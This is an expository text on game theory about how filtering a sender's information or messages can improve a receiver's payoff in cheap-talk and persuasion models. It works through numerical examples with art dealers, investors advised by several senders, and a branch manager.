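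The dealer would get 1/3 from selling only originals and (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/2 from selling everything, so the filter must give him another 1/6. Letting him sell every good fake would add 1/3, so half of them is enough. The filter therefore signals "buy" for all originals and half the good fakes. After "don't buy", the piece is twice as likely to be a bad fake as a good one, which leaves the dealer indifferent about selling it. The buyer's payoff is (1 − 0.75)/3 = 1/12, and the dealer's is 1/2. An appraiser could run this filter with a test that good fakes pass half the time, if the dealer saw only the result.

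The dealer is honest because he fears selling a bad fake. Let L be his loss from selling one. If L is at least 1, he will sell only originals, and the buyer gets 1/3. If L is lower, the filter must let him sell a share 1 − L of the good fakes. When L is 1/3, this cancels the buyer's whole gain, and below that she won't agree to buy under any filter.

With several disputed states, the receiver may do best to concede one that she particularly dislikes. Suppose there are four equally likely types of piece:

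| Piece | Buyer | Dealer | Buyer's loss per unit of dealer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | agreed |
| Studio copy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good fake | −1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bad fake | −5 | −2.5 | agreed |

A good fake is three times as bad for the buyer as a copy, but the dealer gains six times as much from selling a good fake as from selling a copy. Conceding a third of the good fakes is enough to make him honest, and leaves her with a payoff of 1/8. If she conceded the copies first, she would have to concede all of them and a sixth of the good fakes, and her payoff would be only 1/16.

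### Whether the sender gains too

In the original example the filter raises both payoffs from 0 to 1/3. Arieli and colleagues prove that with two actions a filter that helps the sender never hurts the receiver. If she already followed him without a filter, he would get his preferred action in every state, and no filter could improve on that. So a filter can help him only if she ignores him without it and follows him with it, and she follows him only if her payoff is at least as high as it would be if she ignored him.

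The reverse doesn't hold. If a good fake cost the buyer only 0.5 in the original example, she would follow a fully informed dealer's advice and buy both originals and good fakes. She would get 1/6 and he would get 2/3. If he couldn't distinguish good fakes from bad ones, her payoff would rise to 1/3 and his would fall to 1/3.

The algorithm finds the best filter for the sender by swapping the two roles. It starts from his preferred action in every disputed state and switches states to the receiver's preferred action until she is willing to follow. In the case that needed randomisation, the resulting filter passes two thirds of the good fakes, which gives the dealer 5/9 and the buyer nothing. Any share between a half and two thirds supports trade. Below a half, the dealer would recommend the fakes that fail, and above two thirds, the buyer would no longer follow his recommendation.

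A sender may also limit his own knowledge. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) study a sender who publicly commits to an experiment, sees the result privately, and can then send any message he likes. They give an algorithm for finding his best experiment when there are two states. Whether he can communicate anything depends more on how his and the receiver's payoffs change from one state to the other than on whether they rank the actions alike in a given state.

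### A sender who can commit

Ichihashi asks the same question about Bayesian persuasion. A designer chooses the most informative signal available to the sender, who can then choose any garbling of it. The receiver, who again has two actions, sees which garbling the sender chose and its result.

If a restriction makes the receiver better off than she would be with no information, the sender must get at least as much as he would if she always took his favourite single action. Otherwise, there would be a recommendation, say "don't buy", that she strictly preferred to follow but he would rather see reversed. She would also strictly prefer to follow "buy", so he could relabel a few "don't buy" cases as "buy" and she would still follow the recommendation. He would therefore garble the signal further, and the restriction would not produce its intended outcome.

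Ichihashi finds the receiver's best restriction by reversing the roles. In this "flipped game", the receiver designs the signal, and the sender sees it and chooses the action. Whenever a restriction can help the receiver, the best one is the signal she would choose in the flipped game, and it gives her the same payoff as she would get in that game.

In the flipped game the receiver maximises her payoff subject to the same condition on the sender's payoff as in cheap talk. So with two actions, her best payoff with a filter is the same whether or not the sender can commit, although his payoff without a filter does depend on commitment. In the original example, a dealer who could commit and faced no filter would recommend all the originals and a fifth of the good fakes. The buyer would be just willing to follow his recommendations, and the dealer would get 0.4. He would oppose the filter that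 gives the buyer 1/3, because it would lower his own payoff to 1/3. In cheap talk he would welcome the same filter, because it raises his payoff from 0.

Ichihashi has in mind online retailers that use customer data to decide what to recommend. In one example, a product's value to a consumer, compared with her next best option, is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2. The seller gets that value plus 2 from a sale, perhaps because he cares about his reputation as well as the price. With full data, he recommends the product whenever its value exceeds −2. On average, the consumer then gets nothing and the seller gets 1.6. If a regulator lets him learn only whether the value exceeds −1, the consumer gets 0.3 and the seller 1.5. Their total rises from 1.6 to 1.8, the highest possible. The consumer would get 0.4 if she knew the value herself, but no restriction can achieve that, because the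 seller would want to recommend some products she should refuse.

### Senders whom a filter cannot improve

A filter does not raise the receiver's payoff if the sender prefers the same action in every state, because nothing the sender could learn would change which action he prefers. Ichihashi proves this for the case of two actions and a sender who can commit. Examples of such senders are the prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a dealer who loses nothing by selling bad fakes.

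For cheap talk, Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proves a version for any number of actions, provided that the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. Such a sender must be indifferent among all the messages he sends, since otherwise he would always send the best one. If he learns more, he is therefore willing to ignore the extra information and communicate as before. The receiver's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs cannot fall, even if she can garble his messages or commit to a randomised response.

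Filtering also cannot help the receiver when there are two states and the sender can commit and has only one optimal policy. Ichihashi shows that any restricted signal the sender would pass on intact is then less informative than the signal the sender would choose freely. This holds for any number of receiver actions.

### More than two actions

Ichihashi's method can fail with three actions. Suppose there are two equally likely states. A safe action always gives both players 1. A bold action gives both of them 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. A selfish action gives the receiver 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and always gives the sender −2. In the flipped game, the receiver would reveal the state, the sender would choose the bold action in state 1 and the safe one in state 2, and each would get 1.5 on average. But when the receiver chooses the action, she takes the selfish one if she learns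 that the state is 2. Revealing the state would then give the sender 0 on average, so he would rather reveal nothing and get 1 from the safe action. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm extends to three or more actions.

Filters can still help a lot when there are many actions. In the standard example of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants her action to equal the state, the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. With a bias of 0.1, a fully informed sender can credibly report only whether the state is above or below 0.3, which leaves the receiver with an average squared error of about 0.031.

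Now suppose a filter tells the sender only which fifth of the range contains the number. If he reports it honestly, the receiver's action is on average 0.1 too low for him. If he names the next fifth up, it is 0.1 too high. He therefore has no reason to lie, and the receiver's error falls to about 0.0033, a ninth of what it was. If she instead let a fully informed sender decide, he would always overshoot by 0.1, and her error would be 0.01. This fits the result in Ivanov (2010), *Informational control and organizational design*. Earlier work had found that delegating to a perfectly informed expert beats communicating with him when their disagreement is small enough, and Ivanov shows that limiting the precision of the expert's information reverses this ranking.

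Equal intervals may not be the best filter. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) reports recent work by Ambrus and Zhao showing that filters which do not preserve the order of the states can help even in this simple model. In *Information Design and Strategic Communication*, Krähmer (2021) lets the receiver choose the filter at random and keep her choice secret. Because she knows which filter produced the sender's information and he doesn't, she can check whether his report is consistent with that filter. This brings her close to the payoff she would get with complete information, even when their interests differ widely.

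Jain and Roy filter information about something the expert doesn't know, and leave her private knowledge unfiltered. They consider a headquarters that must choose how much capacity to build. A regional manager knows local conditions, and neither side knows future demand. The manager always wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap grows with demand, so good news about demand makes her less credible on local conditions. Headquarters can commission a public study of demand. In their main example, a fully revealing study would let the manager credibly distinguish five levels of local conditions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. The best study is vaguer, and lets her distinguish four levels after one result and two after the other.

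If that study is all headquarters knows about demand, blurring it also makes headquarters' own forecast worse. Headquarters can avoid this by keeping the raw data and publishing only a coarse summary, since the manager's incentives depend on what she has seen. In Jain and Roy's calculations for the common-study case, some blurring is best for about four in ten of the priors they try.

### Doubt about whether the sender knows anything

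So far the receiver has known how well informed the sender is. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) suppose that she doesn't. The title alludes to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He argued that a bullshitter, who neither knows nor cares about the truth, is a greater enemy of it than a liar. The paper uses the uniform model above, mostly with two messages, "low" and "high". With some probability the sender knows nothing about the state and wants the receiver's action to be as high or as low as possible.

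An informed sender with bias b says "low" when the state is below 0.5 − 2b. The receiver would learn most from a cutoff of 0.5, so he says "high" too often for her. An uninformed sender who would also try to raise her action always says "high". The receiver then raises her action less when she hears "high". This makes "high" more attractive to an informed sender who had avoided it because her action would have been too high for him. He says it even more often, and both he and the receiver are worse off.

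An uninformed sender who wants low actions always says "low". The receiver therefore lowers her action less when she hears "low", so the informed sender is more willing to say it. His dividing line moves up, at first towards the middle. With a bias of 0.2, for example, if the receiver is sure that the sender is informed, the line is at 0.1 and her average squared error is 0.061. If there is instead a 10% chance that the sender is uninformed and wants low actions, the line moves to about 0.23 and her error falls to 0.054. Her error would have risen to 0.073 if the line had stayed at 0.1.

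This benefit depends on the sender's bias and on how likely he is to be uninformed. It has disappeared once the chance of an uninformed sender reaches 30%. With a bias of 0.1, the informed sender already sets his cutoff at 0.3, so there is less to correct, and a 10% chance of an uninformed sender raises the receiver's error from 0.031 to 0.038.

Srivastava and colleagues also consider an uninformed sender who is equally likely to want high or low actions. A small chance of facing such a sender can again help the receiver. It also allows some communication with an informed sender whose bias is up to 1/2, whereas in the ordinary model no communication is possible once the bias reaches 1/4.

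## Filtering what two or more senders know

A second sender can sometimes make a filter unnecessary, even when both senders are fully informed and have the same preferences. Suppose two partners own the gallery in the art-dealer example. Both can tell originals, good fakes and bad fakes apart, and each has the dealer's original payoffs. Each partner recommends only originals, and the buyer buys only if both recommend the piece. Each partner would like to sell a good fake, but he can't do so alone because the other won't recommend it. The buyer gets 1/3, the same as when a filter kept a single dealer from telling the two kinds of fake apart.

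With other preferences, the receiver may learn nothing from two informed senders, and then a filter can help. In the model that follows, the senders all see the same information and send cheap-talk messages at the same time. The receiver chooses between two actions, investing and declining.

### Six outcomes for two senders

Arieli and colleagues show that with two senders the receiver's highest equilibrium payoff always comes from one of six outcomes:

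1. She invests only in states where she and both senders prefer investing.
2. She declines only in states where she and both senders prefer declining.
3. She does what sender 1 prefers in every state.
4. She does what sender 2 prefers in every state.
5. She always invests.
6. She always declines.

In outcome 1, either sender can veto an investment. Each says "invest" exactly in the states where all three players prefer it, and the receiver invests only if both say so. Neither sender wants to veto in those states. In every other state both say "decline", so neither can change the receiver's decision alone. Outcome 2 swaps the two actions, so either sender can make her invest. In outcomes 3 and 4 she listens to one sender and ignores the other, and in outcomes 5 and 6 she ignores both.

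Outcome 2 is at least as good for her as always investing, because the two differ only in states where she would rather decline. Likewise, outcome 1 is at least as good as always declining. So she has only four candidates to compare.

The list rests on an earlier result in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022). The paper examines which policies would lead the senders to report honestly to a trusted mediator, who hears both reports and recommends an action, possibly at random. A policy gives the probability of investing in each state. If one sender prefers investing in state s and the other prefers declining in state t, the senders will report honestly only if the probability of investing is at least as high in s as in t.

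To see why, suppose the first sender reports t and the second reports s. If the state is s, the first sender is lying to get an investment, and to deter him the mediator must recommend investing no more often than after two honest reports of s. If the state is t, the second sender is lying to prevent an investment, and to deter him the mediator must recommend investing at least as often as after two honest reports of t. Both conditions can hold only if the mediator recommends investing at least as often after two reports of s as after two reports of t. If so, the mediator can recommend investing after the conflicting reports with a probability halfway between those two.

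These comparisons between pairs of states are the only conditions the senders impose. The policies that satisfy them form a set, and at each corner of that set every probability is 0 or 1. The receiver's payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it is highest at one of the corners, and she gains nothing from randomising. The conditions depend only on which action each sender prefers in each state, not on how strongly he prefers it or on the prior.

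*Mediated Cheap Talk Design* also shows that adding a second sender can raise a sender's payoff almost as much as commitment would. In an example with six states and two senders who have identical preferences, each sender can get about 0.754. A single sender would get 0.5 without commitment and about 0.758 with it. The receiver gets 1 in the senders' favourite equilibrium, the same as she would get with no information, and 7/6 in her own favourite.

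### When conflicting reports deter nobody

Now suppose an investor hears from two senders about a project. There are three equally likely states, and declining gives everyone 0. Investing gives these gains:

| State | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The receiver wants to invest in states a and b and decline in state c, which would give her an expected payoff of 2/3. With no information she declines, since always investing would give her −1/3.

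None of the six outcomes gets her more than 0. The three players never all prefer investing in the same state, so she never invests in outcome 1. They never all prefer declining either, so she always invests in outcome 2 and gets −1/3. If she follows sender 1, she invests in states a and c and gets −2/3. Following sender 2 also gives her −2/3.

When the senders' reports differ, the receiver may not be able to tell who lied. Suppose sender 1 reports a and sender 2 reports c. The state may be a, with sender 2 lying to prevent an investment that would lower his payoff by 1. Or it may be c, with sender 1 lying to get an investment that would raise his payoff by 1. If she invests, she rewards sender 1 for lying in c, and if she declines, she rewards sender 2 for lying in a.

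Randomizing doesn't solve this. To deter sender 2, the receiver must invest after these reports at least as often as in a, and to deter sender 1, no more often than in c. So she must invest at least as often in c as in a. In the opposite conflict, where sender 1 reports c and sender 2 reports b, the same reasoning shows that she must invest at least as often in c as in b. If she invests in c with probability q, her payoff is therefore at most (q + q − 3q)/3 = −q/3, which is never above 0.

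### The best filter as a linear program

Suppose a filter tells both senders only whether the state is c. If it isn't, each sender expects to gain (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 from investment, so neither wants to veto it. If it is c, both would like the receiver to invest, but each says "decline" and neither can get her to invest by changing only their own message. The receiver therefore invests in a and b only and gets the full payoff of 2/3. The filter doesn't directly remove any information she needs, because she never needed to distinguish a from b. Each sender's payoff rises from 0 to 1/3.

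The filter works by making each sender accept a bad state along with a good one. Without the filter, sender 1 wants to block the investment when he knows that the state is b, and the receiver can't overrule him without also rewarding sender 2 for lying in c.

As with one sender, the best filter of this kind needs only two signals. Here "invest" replaces every signal after which all three players prefer investing, and "decline" replaces the rest.

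Let xᵢ be the probability that the filter signals "invest" in state i. Let Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ be the gains of sender 1, sender 2 and the receiver from investing in that state, each multiplied by the state's prior probability. The best filter then solves this linear program:

maximise Σ Cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ Aᵢxᵢ ≥ 0, Σ Bᵢxᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The first two constraints mean that neither sender expects to lose from investing after "invest", so neither uses his veto. With k states, the program has k variables and 2k + 2 constraints.

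Having two senders helps because there is no constraint on what they want after "decline". A single sender must also be content to see the receiver decline, or he will say "invest" after both signals. If the receiver in the example could consult only sender 1, the one-sender algorithm would signal "invest" only in a. Sender 1 would then be indifferent after "decline", and the receiver would get 1/3. Adding the second sender doubles her payoff, although his preferences are no closer to hers than sender 1's.

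Arieli and colleagues write the program without the prior probabilities, which works when all states are equally likely but can give the wrong filter otherwise. Suppose a has probability 0.6 and the other two states have 0.2 each. The unweighted program would still merge all of a with all of b. Sender 2's gains from investing after "invest" would then sum to 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.2, and he would veto it. If the program is weighted by the priors, the filter sends "invest" only two thirds of the time in state a. This is just low enough that he doesn't veto it, and the receiver gets 0.6. Without a filter, she would always invest and get 0.2.

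The last step is to check the receiver's incentives. She is always willing to invest after "invest", since the program could otherwise set that signal's probability to zero. She must also be willing to decline after "decline", and she is if her payoff from the filter is at least Σ Cᵢ, her payoff from always investing. If the program's best solution fails this test, no filter can make outcome 1 an equilibrium. The original example passes easily, because the filter gives her 2/3 and always investing gives her −1/3.

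A full search runs this program, its mirror image for outcome 2, and the one-sender algorithm for each of the two senders. The receiver picks the best result, or ignores both senders if that is better. In the example, the mirror program finds nothing useful because it requires a signal after which both senders are content to decline. Their gains from investing add up to more than 0 in every state, so at least one of them always wants to invest.

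### Getting a sender's preferences wrong

Suppose that sender 1 loses 3 rather than 1 when the receiver invests in b. Without a filter, the receiver still gets 0, because sender 1 already preferred declining in b. With the filter that merges a and b, sender 1 now expects (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 from investing when the state isn't c, so he vetoes every investment. Listening to sender 2 alone doesn't help, because he wants the receiver to invest after both signals. The receiver's payoff with this filter therefore falls from 2/3 to 0.

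A different filter recovers most of the loss. The program is now to maximise (xₐ + x_b − 3x_c)/3 subject to

2xₐ − 3x_b + x_c ≥ 0 for sender 1, and

−xₐ + 2x_b + x_c ≥ 0 for sender 2.

Investing in a helps both the receiver and sender 1, so xₐ = 1. With x_c = 0, sender 1 then accepts any x_b up to 2/3, and sender 2 accepts any x_b of at least 1/2. Raising x_c would allow x_b to rise by only a third as much, and the receiver loses three times as much from investing in c as she gains from investing in b. So the best filter signals "invest" always in a, with probability 2/3 in b, and never in c. Her payoff is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9. After "decline", the state is three times as likely to be c as b, so she prefers to decline.

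The table shows her payoff for different sizes of sender 1's loss in b.

| Sender 1's loss in b | Filter that merges a and b | Best filter when either sender can veto | Best filter when she consults only sender 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With the right filter, her payoff falls gradually as the loss grows, but with the merging filter it drops from 2/3 to 0 as soon as the loss exceeds 2. A designer who believed the loss was 1.9 when it was 2.1 would therefore lose the whole gain. A filter is vulnerable to this kind of error because it makes each sender average over several states. The strength of his preferences then matters, whereas without a filter only their direction does.

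The designer can guard against a larger loss by signaling "invest" in only two thirds of b from the start. The receiver then gets 5/9 instead of 2/3 when the loss is 1, but sender 1 stays willing for any loss up to 3.

Sender 2 also becomes less valuable as sender 1's loss grows. When that loss is 3, the receiver could ignore sender 2 and still get 5/9. When it is 5, giving sender 2 a veto lowers the receiver's payoff, because the filter has to let through some investments in c to keep both senders willing.

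### Three senders and a majority

With three or more equally informed senders, the receiver does not need a filter. Each sender reports the state, and she takes her best action for the state that a majority report. If the others tell the truth, a single false report does not change her action, so no sender gains by lying. In the investment example she gets 2/3. Arieli and colleagues point out that this works whatever the senders want. It also works for any number of actions. A filter could only remove useful information, because she already takes her best action in every state.

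The argument depends on each sender acting alone. In state c of the example, senders 1 and 2 both gain from investing. If they agree to report a, they outvote an honest third sender, and the receiver loses 3.

*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies rules that can withstand such agreements. The setting again has a trusted mediator and two actions. A rule is k-resilient if no group of up to k senders can change its reports in a way that makes every member better off. With n senders, the majority rule is k-resilient whenever k is less than n/2, because the honest senders still outnumber the liars. If half or more of the senders can collude, their preferences matter again.

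Suppose the example has a third sender, who gains 1 whenever the receiver invests, and any two senders may collude. If senders 1 and 3 report a and sender 2 reports c, either the state is a and sender 2 is lying alone, or the state is c and the other two are lying together. As in the two-sender case, the receiver can deter both kinds of lie only if she invests at least as often in c as in a. The same reasoning, applied to reports of c from sender 1 and b from the others, shows that she must also invest at least as often in c as in b. Her payoff is therefore at most 0, as it is with two senders.

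The filter that merges a and b is useful again. With it, all three senders want the receiver to invest when the state isn't c, so she can invest only if all three say "invest". In c, any two may collude, but the third still says "decline". This gives her a payoff of 2/3.

If all the senders can collude, this fails too. In c they all want the investment, so they all say "invest". The two-sender version has the same weakness, since both senders gain by lying together in c. A receiver who expects collusion could consult only sender 1, with the filter that tells him whether the state is a. She would get only 1/3, but sender 1 would gain nothing by joining a lie, because he is indifferent after "decline". Sender 2 might still pay him to join. *Resilient Information Aggregation* has a stricter standard for such cases, strong resilience, under which no member of a group may gain from a joint lie,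 even if other members lose.

The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of senders, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. Arieli and colleagues prove that, with m states, all the groups together impose at most about m² conditions, each requiring the receiver to take a given action at least as often in one state as in another. An algorithm can find these conditions in polynomial time without checking every group, and a linear program then finds the best resilient outcome for the receiver.

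The intended application is websites that combine reviews into a recommendation. One person can open many accounts on such a site, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, so three accounts that agree may belong to a single sender.

### Which equilibrium the senders play

Even if nobody colludes, the senders may settle on an equilibrium that is worse for the receiver. Arieli and colleagues show that with three or more senders, every outcome that gives her at least her no-information payoff is an equilibrium. No single sender can change the result under the majority rule, which makes these other outcomes as stable as her best one.

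In the investment example with three senders, they could all say "invest" in a and b, and also in two thirds of the cases where the state is c, chosen by a random draw they all see. After hearing "invest", the receiver would expect exactly 0 from investing, so she would be just willing to do it. All three senders prefer this to telling the truth. None of them can change the outcome alone, since the other two would outvote him, and none wants to. The receiver loses her whole gain, much as the judge did when facing a single prosecutor who could commit.

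A designer can try to give participants a way to break bad equilibria. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) gives an example in which analysts advise a firm, and in one equilibrium they always lie. One participant can propose a different rule, which swaps the actions the firm takes after certain pairs of reports. She would lose from the swap if the analysts were telling the truth and gain if they were lying, so she proposes it only in the bad equilibrium, which breaks it. This depends on what the agents know about each other. Such knowledge can help a designer who wants truth-telling to be the only equilibrium, but the paper proves that it never helps one who is satisfied if truth-telling is one of several.

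*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) provides some experimental evidence on whether people find the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Two experts advised a decision-maker on two issues at once, with 129,600 equally likely states. In theory, she could always work out the state from the two recommendations. In one treatment, each expert was unbiased on one issue, so she only had to follow each expert on the issue where he was unbiased. Just under a quarter of the decisions were exactly right, and many more were close.

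In the other treatments, the decision-maker had to compare both recommendations on both issues, and full revelation disappeared. The main problem was that decision-makers treated the two issues as if they were unrelated. Most experts exaggerated in the direction of their own interest, but consistently enough that a decision-maker could have inferred the state. Vespa and Wilson also describe an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, in which senders revealed significantly less when they could send pairs of messages that pointed to an impossible state.

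These experiments didn't include filters, and a rule such as "invest only if both say so" is much simpler than the calculation the subjects failed at. Still, the results suggest that a receiver shouldn't count on people to play an equilibrium just because one exists.

### More than two actions

With two actions, any response to conflicting reports gives one of the two senders suspected of lying what he wants. With more actions, the receiver may have a response that both of them dislike. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, use this idea to derive a general test for full revelation with two fully informed senders. In their model, each player wants the policy to be as close as possible to his own ideal point. Full revelation is an equilibrium exactly when, for every pair of conflicting reports, the receiver has a policy that leaves neither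 sender better off for having lied.

Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than she does, and a right-wing analyst more on the military. If their reports conflict, she can spend everything on healthcare, which is the worst result for both analysts when their biases are large. By Ambrus and Takahashi's test, the analysts can therefore reveal the state however biased they are, and she doesn't need a filter. If no policy is bad enough for both senders, large biases make full revelation impossible, and a filter might help. The linear program doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes two actions.

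Healthcare is an extreme punishment for what might be an honest mistake. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, look for milder punishments when the receiver doesn't know the senders' biases exactly. They assume that the possible policies form a convex set and that the biases may be arbitrarily large. Whenever full revelation is possible in this setting, it is also possible with responses that stay close to the reports when the reports are close to each other. For example, when there is only one issue and both senders want a higher policy than the receiver does, she can choose the lower of their two reports, as Krishna and Morgan had observed.

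Uncertainty about the senders' preferences limits this method too. A receiver who knows the direction of each sender's bias can tailor her response to it, but one who doesn't must use the same response to deter the senders whatever their biases are. Meyer and colleagues show that full revelation is then possible only if it would be possible for every pair of bias directions the senders might have.

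### Senders who see different things

The filters and rules above also require every sender to see the same signal. Suppose that in the original two-sender example each sender's signal has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the other's. Sender 1 sees a signal that the state is c. Before, he was willing to say "decline" because he knew that sender 2 was saying it too. Now there is a small chance that sender 2 has seen the wrong signal and is saying "invest". Sender 1's message affects the receiver's decision only in that case, and there he gains on average if she invests. So he says "invest", and so does sender 2. The receiver learns nothing from them and declines.

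The same thing happens however small the chance of error is, and the majority rule shares this weakness. If one of three senders misreads the state, the other two may disagree with him, and a single liar can then decide the vote. So a filter for several senders should have one output that they all see, such as a published report, because separate briefings might differ.

Some equilibria do survive small errors in the senders' observations. *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) shows that if the state space is large enough, there are equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation as those errors vanish. One round of messages is enough if each sender usually sees the exact state, but the paper's construction needs two rounds if each sees a number near the true one. The investment example has only three states and two actions,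 so it is far from having the large state space this result assumes.

*Resilient Information Aggregation* also allows the senders to have different signals, as long as the action a sender prefers doesn't depend on whom he colludes with. This condition can easily fail. Suppose five senders each see a 0 or a 1, and each wants the receiver's action to match the majority of the five signals. Three see 0 and two see 1. A sender who saw 0 prefers action 0 if he colludes with the other two who saw 0, because together they know that 0 is in the majority. If he colludes with the two who saw 1, he prefers action 1, because two of the three signals he knows are 1s.

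For one sender, ranking the states replaces the linear program. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could do the same for two senders with a common signal. They also don't know of an efficient way to find the filter that is best for one of the two senders.

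## Blurring messages before the receiver sees them

A message filter leaves a sender fully informed but hides part of what he says or does from the receiver. This can help the receiver when the sender conceals what he knows because she could use it against him. The filter makes her less able to do so, and he may then let his behaviour reveal what he knows.

### The branch manager's investment

Whitmeyer illustrates this with a chief operations officer (COO) who must either keep a branch open or close it. She gets 1 for keeping a viable branch open or closing a nonviable one, and 0 otherwise. The prior probability that the branch is viable is 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is, and he also decides whether to invest in new equipment. His payoffs are:

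| Branch | Invests, stays open | Invests, closes | Doesn't invest, stays open | Doesn't invest, closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nonviable | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

He gets 2 if the branch stays open, whatever its state, and 1 for the right investment decision, which is to invest only if the branch is viable. His investment decision is his message to the COO, and it isn't cheap talk because the wrong decision lowers his payoff by 1.

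Suppose first that she sees his investment. If she kept the branch open after one choice and closed it after the other, the manager of a nonviable branch would always make the choice that kept it open, because that gives him at least 2 and the other gives him at most 1. So in equilibrium she learns nothing useful from his investment. She keeps every branch open and is right 2/3 of the time.

Now suppose a middle manager, rather than the COO, sees the investment and reports "fine" whatever the branch manager does. The branch manager's choice can't affect what the COO hears, so he invests only if the branch is viable. His behaviour reveals the state perfectly, but the COO learns nothing from the report, and her payoff is still 2/3.

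The best filter lies between these extremes. The middle manager reports "fine" after every investment. After a non-investment he reports "bad" with probability q and "fine" otherwise, and the COO closes the branch if she hears "bad". The manager of a nonviable branch then gets 2 if he invests. If he doesn't, he expects

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q.

He is willing not to invest as long as q is at most 1/2. The manager of a viable branch invests and gets his maximum payoff of 3. The COO wants to close as many nonviable branches as possible, so the best q is 1/2. She then keeps all the viable branches and closes half of the others, so her payoff is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

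She is also willing to act on the reports. After "bad" she knows that the branch is nonviable, and after "fine" it is viable with probability (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 4/5. The noise has no direct effect on her payoff, because the manager's earlier choice was useless to her, so the whole gain of 1/6 comes from the change in the manager's behaviour.

The COO must not be able to see the messages before they are filtered. If she saw that the manager hadn't invested, she would close the branch every time, and a manager who expected this would invest. The middle manager therefore has to keep half of the bad news from her, even though she would want it at that moment.

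The figure of one half depends on the branch manager's payoffs. If the wrong investment lowers his payoff by c and an open branch is worth v to him, he separates as long as q is no more than c/v. When c is zero, the filter achieves nothing. When c is at least v, the COO doesn't need a filter, because the manager would rather lose the branch than make the wrong investment. Setting q too high reduces the COO's payoff. If an open branch were worth 2.1 to the manager instead of 2, he would always invest at a q of 1/2, and her payoff would drop back to 2/3. With q at 0.45, she would get about 0.82, and he would separate for any v up to 2.22.

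The prior determines which message to blur. If the branch is more likely to be nonviable, the best filter recommends closure after every non-investment and after half of the investments. Whichever state is more likely, the best filter halves the mistakes she would make with no information. The gain is largest when the two states are equally likely, and her accuracy then rises from 50% to 75%.

Noise can also deter senders whose messages the receiver would rather not get. On the academic job market for economists, each candidate can send a special signal of interest to up to two employers. Whitmeyer considers one school and one candidate with a single signal. The candidate's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and an interview is worth that number to him. Using the signal here lowers his payoff by 1/3, because he can't use it elsewhere. The school's payoff is his quality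 if it interviews him and 2/3 if it doesn't.

If the school reads every signal and interviews every sender, all candidates with quality above 1/3 will send one. Their average quality is 2/3, so the school gains nothing. If an email filter deletes 42% of the signals at random, only candidates above about 0.58 find it worth sending one. Their average quality is about 0.79, and the school's payoff rises from 0.667 to 0.696. Without the filter, the school would want to interview all of these stronger candidates, and weaker ones would then start sending signals again.

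### Opacity equals commitment

The COO would not need the middle manager if she could commit to randomly closing half of the branches that don't invest. Commitment always gives a receiver at least as high a payoff as a message filter does.

Whitmeyer proves the converse for a receiver with two actions and any number of states and messages, and calls the result "opacity equals commitment". He assumes that the receiver cares about messages only for the information in them.

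This holds because a filter can copy the best rule the COO could commit to, drawing the action with the same probabilities and passing it to her as a recommendation. If she follows it, the sender faces the same odds as before, so he behaves in the same way. She has only two actions, so disobeying just the recommendation "close" would mean keeping the branch open whatever she hears. She could have committed to that from the start, so it can't give her more than the best rule does. The same argument applies to the recommendation "keep open", so she is willing to follow both.

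A filter is often easier to arrange than a binding promise because it lets the COO do what she thinks best after every report, while the promise would force her to keep open branches she knew were nonviable.

The result also simplifies the search for the best filter, because the designer can ignore the receiver's willingness to follow it. In the commitment problem, there is always a best rule under which the sender uses a single message in each state. Once the designer has fixed which message goes with which state, the rest is a linear program. In the branch example, let p be the probability of closure after an investment and q the probability after a non-investment. The program is

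maximise (2/3)(1 − p) + (1/3)q

subject to q − p ≤ 1/2 for the manager of a nonviable branch and p − q ≤ 1/2 for the manager of a viable one, with both probabilities between 0 and 1. Raising p would allow q to rise by the same amount, but viable branches are twice as common, so the COO would lose twice what she gained. The solution is therefore p = 0 and q = 1/2.

A filter can also protect the receiver from being harmed by advance information. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, with four states, three messages and two actions, the receiver's payoff without a filter depends on the probability of the second state. When that probability passes 13/36, her payoff falls from 0.82 to 0.69, because she becomes too confident about which action is right and the sender stops revealing anything useful. If the probability starts at 13/36 and public news is equally likely to raise or lower it by 1/36, her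 average payoff falls from 0.82 to 0.80 without a filter but rises to 0.85 with the best one.

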